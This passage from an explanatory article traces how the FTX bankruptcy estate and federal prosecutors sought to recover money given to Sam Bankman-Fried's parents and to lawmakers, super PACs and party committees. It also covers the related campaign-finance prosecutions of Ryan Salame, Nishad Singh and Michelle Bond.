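In January 2024, the parents asked the court to dismiss the suit. They argued that Bankman had no fiduciary relationship with FTX, meaning no legal duty to put the company's interests first (CoinDesk, *Sam Bankman-Fried's Parents Ask Court to Dismiss FTX's Lawsuit*, 2024). They also said that they received the gifts and other benefits because of their relationship with their son, and that the debtors had not plausibly alleged that the parents knew of any wrongdoing (CryptoRank, *SBF's Parents Fight FTX's Clawback Attempt*). They did not ask the court to dismiss the claim over the Bahamas property.

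These arguments were stronger against some claims than others. The first, that Bankman owed no fiduciary duty, might have defeated complaints about how he did his work, but the estate can recover a fraudulent transfer without proving a breach of duty. Bankman-Fried's affection for his parents explains why he would give them $10 million, but it also suggests that Alameda got nothing for the money.

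The court never ruled on the request. The debtors filed an expanded complaint in March 2024, and the two sides had agreed to five postponements by that June, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *Alameda Research LLC et al v. Bankman et al* (2023). The estate later dropped the suit without prejudice, so the dismissal itself does not bar a new suit. Protos' *FTX dropped lawsuit against Allan Bankman and Barbara Fried* traced the dismissal to a largely unnoticed court filing from February, apparently in 2025. White dates it to late 2025, perhaps because the press noticed it then. Protos describes the outcome as a settlement, but White found no clear explanation and could not tell whether the parties had settled. Prosecutors never charged either parent.

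EconoTimes' *FTX Creditor Sunil Says Court Filings Allege Parents Involved in Campaign Donations* repeated several of the allegations in December 2026 without mentioning that the estate had dropped the case. The estate is free to sue again, but the deadline for fraudulent transfer claims passed in November 2024. Unless the parents agreed to extend the deadline, a new suit to recover the $10 million or the property would probably be too late.

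## What happened to the money given to lawmakers and political committees?

FTX money funded more than 1,000 American political contributions worth over $200 million, according to the investigations that Cleary reviewed. The debtors traced about as much to charities. FTX executives paid for many of the political contributions with "loans" from the companies, which the investigators found were really transfers of customer or company money to insiders. This finding helped the estate pursue those who then received the money from the insiders.

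Earlier counts were much lower. In late 2022, Bloomberg News found at least $73 million in political donations, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *FTX Bankruptcy Means $73 Million in Political Donations at Risk*. In January 2023, the debtors' lawyers estimated $93 million from March 2020 to November 2022, according to The Block's *FTX debtors want political donations returned by end of the month*.

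The early counts probably missed undisclosed gifts. Schwartz reported in *FTX sends confidential letters to politicians, tells them to pay back $93M* (2023) that Sam claimed to have given Republicans about as much as Democrats, but as "dark money" that reporters could not trace to him. The debtors later had better evidence, because Sullivan & Cromwell compared FTX's internal documents with federal and state campaign-finance filings, and the consultants AlixPartners traced payments out of the companies' bank accounts.

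The $200 million may also include some money counted twice. Cleary includes non-profits tied to FTX among the donors, along with the companies and their executives. If Sam gave money to GAP and GAP then granted it to another group, both payments could be in the total.

### Who gave the money

Sam gave nearly $40 million to Democrats in the 2021–22 election cycle, second only to the financier George Soros, according to Fortune (2022). Ryan Salame, who helped run FTX's Bahamian subsidiary, gave more than $24 million, mostly to Republicans, according to West Hawaii Today's *Top FTX executive sentenced to 7 1/2 years in prison* (2024). Together these would make up about $64 million of Bloomberg's $73 million. Nishad Singh, the engineering director, also gave large sums, and his biggest known gifts went to Democratic groups.

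At least $27 million of Sam's $40 million went to Protect Our Future in 2022, according to *Lawmakers quick to unload campaign contributions from FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022), an Associated Press survey published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. This super PAC campaigned for some of the candidates GAP endorsed. It spent up to $2 million on advertisements for Lucy McBath, who defeated Representative Carolyn Bourdeaux in Georgia. Bourdeaux pointed out that nobody can refund this kind of spending. McBath never received the money, and the advertising sellers had provided a service for it. No available account shows that Protect Our Future returned anything.

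GAP's own PAC handled far less money, raising $85,131 in 2021 and $299,570 in 2022, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Guarding Against Pandemics Pac*. The PAC continued operating after GAP stopped lobbying. On 30 June 2025, it still had $101,762 and was spending about $31 a month, according to ProPublica.

Gabriel also donated personally. LittleSis' *People Have Given To* lists gifts of $2,900 to several Democrats, including Senators Patty Murray and Ron Wyden. Gabriel was not an FTX executive, and Schwartz noted that it was unclear which of Sam's associates the debtors would count as FTX donors.

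GAP tracked the candidates that the brothers' network had supported. *Not just one bad apple*, White's account of the estate's later lawsuits, describes a GAP spreadsheet in which someone had written that several dozen candidates from both parties "are in congress and owe us favors".

### What lawmakers did with it

Most members of Congress had received only a few thousand dollars. The legal limit for a gift to a candidate was $2,900 per election, or $5,800 for a primary and general election combined. The amounts below come from The Texas Tribune's *Beto O'Rourke returned $1 million check from FTX's Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022), Fortune, The Philadelphia Inquirer and Blockworks' *Yes, Prosecutors Will Claw Back FTX Money From US Lawmakers*.

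| Recipient | Gift | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|
| Beto O'Rourke, Democratic candidate for governor of Texas | $1,000,000 from Sam | Returned it on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy |
| Senator Dick Durbin, Democrat | $2,900 from Sam | Promised it to charity in November 2022 |
| Representative Jesús García, Democrat | $2,900 from Sam | Gave it to a Chicago charity in November 2022 |
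| Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, Democrat | $16,600 from Sam | Promised it to a Bronx charity in November 2022 |
| Representative Ruben Gallego, Democrat | $5,800 from Sam | Gave it to Andrea Salinas, an incoming Democratic representative, by mid-December 2022 |
| Representative Bob Latta, Republican | $2,900 from Salame | Surrendered it to the federal government in early 2023 |

Gallego's choice was pointed, because Sam had spent millions backing one of Salinas's opponents in an Oregon primary.

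Lawmakers in both parties usually gave the money to charity. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming leader of the House Democrats, gave to the American Diabetes Association, and Republican Senator Lisa Murkowski gave to a writers' retreat in Alaska. Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote GAP had once sought through advertising, chose a West Virginia food bank. Representative Glenn Thompson, a Pennsylvania Republican, gave to non-profits serving rural communities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lawmakers are donating Bankman-Fried's campaign contributions* (2022). Angie Craig, a Minnesota Democrat, instead promised the money to a fund for FTX's customers.

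The main Democratic committees were more cautious and set aside about $1.17 million until the bankruptcy lawyers told them where to send it. The Democratic National Committee held $815,000, the party's House campaign committee $250,000 and its Senate committee $103,000 (Dolor, 2022, *Democrats To Return a Portion of Money Received From Disgraced FTX Founder*).

The fullest tally is by Hamilton, Ligon and Napolitano (2023), in *Congress' FTX Problem*, an article for CoinDesk. They found that 196 members of the new Congress, more than one in three, had taken direct contributions from Sam or other FTX executives. Gizmodo gave the breakdown of what the recipients told them:

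| Response by January 2023 | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave or would give the money to charity | 34 | 17% |
| Held it and awaited instructions | 14 | 7% |
| Had returned it | 5 | 3% |
| Did not respond | 143 | 73% |

Lawmakers who said nothing did not necessarily keep the money, and some of the 143 may have given it up later. An earlier NBC News count covered only the 59 candidates who had received money from Sam, and found that just under half had given it to charity or planned to. The results may differ because some donors were better known than others. Salame had given to 93 politicians, more than Sam or Singh, but public anger in late 2022 was directed mainly at Sam.

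Money from GAP's PAC attracted less attention. The PAC gave $1,000 to Morgan McGarvey, a Kentucky Democrat, on 16 May 2022, according to ProPublica's *PAC Contributions from Guarding Against Pandemics Pac to Morgan Mcgarvey For Congress*. McGarvey gave Sam's own contribution to local charities after winning the election, but the available accounts don't mention the PAC's $1,000. Conole for Congress paid the PAC $1,000 on 8 November 2023. ProPublica's *PAC Contributions to Guarding Against Pandemics Pac in the 2024 cycle* lists this as a contribution, but it was more likely a refund, because a campaign would have little reason to fund an almost inactive PAC.

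### The debtors' warnings

Giving the money to charity distanced a politician from FTX but returned nothing to FTX's creditors. Brett Kappel, a campaign-finance lawyer, told the Associated Press in mid-December 2022 that it would be "prudent" to set the money aside, because the estate would probably ask for it.

On 19 December 2022, the FTX debtors announced a procedure for recipients to return payments voluntarily, as Debevoise's *Can Crypto Debtors Claw Back Pre-Bankruptcy Transfers?* (2023) describes. They warned that giving an equivalent sum to charity "does not prevent the FTX Debtors from seeking recovery" from the original recipient or from anyone who received the money later. A campaign that had received $2,900 and given the same amount to a food bank could therefore still owe the debtors $2,900. Many lawmakers had already made such donations by the time of the warning.

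On 5 February 2023 the debtors said they were sending confidential letters to politicians, political committees and other recipients, asking them to return the money by 28 February. According to Forkast, the debtors reserved the right to sue after that date and would seek interest from the day they filed suit. They also repeated the warning about charity.

No published account identifies a lawmaker who gave the money to charity and then had to pay again, though the accounts do not rule it out. The government later published a long list of political donations it had recovered, but reporters do not seem to have compared it with the lawmakers' earlier announcements. Lawsuits over the smaller gifts were never likely. The smallest of the estate's suits against political groups that White lists is for $750,000, more than 250 times the usual gift to a candidate.

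### Collecting from campaigns and committees

The Justice Department also sought the money. In early 2023 it told campaigns to surrender FTX-linked donations to the US Marshals, the federal agency that handles forfeited property. The Republicans Marc Molinaro, Elise Stefanik, Brian Fitzpatrick and Lori Chavez-DeRemer complied, as did Latta. Recipients now faced two claims to the same money, though both claimants said they were collecting it for the victims of the fraud. According to Ray's second report, many recipients had paid one or the other by June 2023.

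State parties had received larger sums. The Democratic Party of Oregon reported a $500,000 contribution in October 2022, the largest in its history, from Prime Trust, a Nevada company. It later amended its reports to name Singh as the source. The party gave up the money on 10 July 2023, according to Willamette Week (2023), and its leading members had to refill its accounts.

Many of the largest recipients held out longer. In November 2024, as the deadline for suing approached, the estate filed more than thirty lawsuits within a few days. White lists 14 political groups among the defendants, with gifts totalling about $39.7 million. The largest recipient was One Nation, a conservative 501(c)(4) that had received $15.5 million through Salame and Sam. Two of the 14 were super PACs. The other 12, which had received about $33.4 million, were non-profits that could keep their donors private, which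 supports the explanation that early counts missed undisclosed gifts.

Some of these gifts had passed through GAP:

- Fair Democracy, which supports Democratic candidates, received $2 million.
- FWD.us received $1.8 million.
- Voto Latino, which encourages Latino voters, received $1 million.
- Prosperity Alliance, which supports Republicans, received $1.17 million, partly from Sam directly and partly through GAP.

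The first three gifts had also passed through Planning for Tomorrow. So the estate did follow money beyond GAP, which had little left to pay with.

Other groups settled, and on 10 December 2024 the debtors reported recovering $14.5 million in political donations, according to The Defiant's *FTX Debtors Retrieve $14.5M of Political Donations*. House Majority PAC, which supports Democratic candidates for the House, returned $6 million, and its Senate counterpart, Senate Majority PAC, returned $3 million. Forward Action Fund, People for the American Way and Mind the Gap (the group associated with Sam's mother) returned over $1 million each, so the other 22 groups returned less than $2.5 million combined.

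Not all of the $14.5 million had arrived. Senate Majority PAC had paid only $2 million by 2026, in instalments in December 2024 and December 2025, according to NOTUS's *Political Committees Are Still Forfeiting Crypto Kingpins' Tainted Contributions*. The debtors had evidently counted the full $3 million that it agreed to pay. The $2 million and House Majority PAC's $6 million went to the US Marshals, so the debtors' total also included money that the government collected.

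Prosecutors were negotiating with several Democratic groups over $13.25 million donated in the names of Sam and Singh. In late 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan, who had presided over Sam's trial, gave them until 15 January 2025 to keep negotiating, according to CoinGape's *Judge Grants More Time For US Government To Negotiate FTX Donation Return*. Future Forward, the main super PAC behind Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, paid the FTX Recovery Trust $3.35 million on 12 February, and Women Vote, the super PAC of EMILYs List, paid it $1.1 million the next day. Shaw (2025), in *Dem Super PACs Refund FTX Money Under DOJ Pressure*, attributed both refunds to pressure from prosecutors.

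Later that month the court issued its final order on the property Sam had to forfeit. The order listed more than 250 political donations that recipients had given up, including some made by other executives, according to CoinDesk's *Private Jets, Political Cash Among $1B in Sam Bankman-Fried's Forfeited Assets* (2025).

### The six dismissed suits

In July 2025 FTX agreed to dismiss suits that had sought about $28.75 million from six political organisations, as Wittenberg reported in *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (2025). The six were mostly aligned with Republicans and included the Congressional Leadership Fund and the Senate Leadership Fund, the main Republican super PACs for the House and Senate, and American Prosperity Alliance, a non-profit linked to the former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy. One Nation, listed by White at $15.5 million, was almost certainly another,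 because no six other groups on White's list have amounts totalling much more than $16 million.

The dismissals look like settlements, though the parties did not publish the terms. NOTUS found that the Congressional Leadership Fund paid $825,000 that July and the Senate Leadership Fund paid $1.05 million in August. American Prosperity Alliance confirmed that "all payments have been made" but did not say how much.

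| Super PAC | Received | Known payments | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Majority PAC (Democratic) | $6 million | $6 million | 100% |
| Women Vote (Democratic) | $2.25 million | $1.75 million | 78% |
| Senate Majority PAC (Democratic) | $3 million | $2 million | 67% |
| Senate Leadership Fund (Republican) | $3.5 million | $1.05 million | 30% |
| Congressional Leadership Fund (Republican) | $2.75 million | $825,000 | 30% |

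Both Republican super PACs paid exactly 30 percent of what they had received, so the estate probably offered them the same terms. If all six defendants settled at that rate, the estate recovered about $8.6 million of the $28.75 million.

The Democratic super PACs agreed to worse terms. Senate Majority PAC says it will return everything. Women Vote paid $650,000 in April 2026, its latest payment, and still owed another $650,000, according to NOTUS. Together with the earlier $1.1 million, these sums slightly exceed what it had received, and the available accounts do not explain why. The Michigan Democratic Party says it returned everything in 2025.

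One possible reason for the difference is that prosecutors negotiated with the Democratic groups, while the estate sued the Republican groups. Prosecutors could treat the donations as proceeds of a crime for which a jury had already convicted Sam. The estate had to weigh any offer against the cost and risk of proving its case in bankruptcy court. Political embarrassment may also have mattered, since Democratic groups had taken most of the money Sam gave openly.

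The $14.5 million reported in December 2024, the later payments by named groups and the Oregon party's $500,000 add up to about $22 million, around a tenth of the $200 million that investigators identified. The true recovery must be higher, because it also includes lawmakers' payments, the Michigan party's money and any settlements whose amounts are secret.

### The criminal cases

A straw donor gives someone else's money under their own name. Prosecutors said the scheme at FTX let Sam exceed the legal limits on his own contributions, use company money that campaigns could not lawfully accept, and hide his support for Republicans. The indictment of December 2022 charged him with conspiring to break campaign-finance laws, and a new version in February 2023 also alleged that FTX had used customers' deposits to make tens of millions of dollars in illegal contributions to both parties, Fortune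 (2023) reported.

Sam never stood trial on that charge. After the Bahamas extradited him to the United States, its government told American prosecutors that the extradition did not cover campaign-finance offences. A country that receives a suspect can generally try them only for the offences the extradition covered, so the prosecutors left the charge out of the trial. They still described the scheme when they asked for a long sentence, and named Singh and Salame as the two straw donors.

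Singh pleaded guilty and cooperated with the government. He testified that he had made some donations on Sam's instructions and had signed blank cheques for political contributions.

Salame pleaded guilty in September 2023 to conspiring to make unlawful political contributions and defraud the Federal Election Commission, and to conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In May 2024 a judge sentenced him to 90 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $6 million in forfeiture and more than $5 million in restitution. Salame and his co-conspirators made over 300 unlawful contributions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Prosecutors put the total at more than $100 million, according to Courthouse News' *Former FTX executive Ryan Salame sentenced to 7.5 years*. The estate's list is longer because the estate did not need to show that a donation had broken election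 law.

The remaining case is against Michelle Bond, a cryptocurrency lobbyist who is married to Salame and ran for Congress as a Republican. In August 2024, prosecutors charged her with taking illegal campaign money from FTX. Salame claimed that prosecutors had agreed to spare her in return for his guilty plea, which they denied (Fortune, 2024). In June 2026, a judge rejected that argument and refused to dismiss the indictment (Law360, *FTX Exec's Wife Must Face Campaign Finance Charges*). Her trial is due to begin in spring 2027 (Law360, *FTX Exec's Wife Headed For Spring Campaign Finance Trial*).
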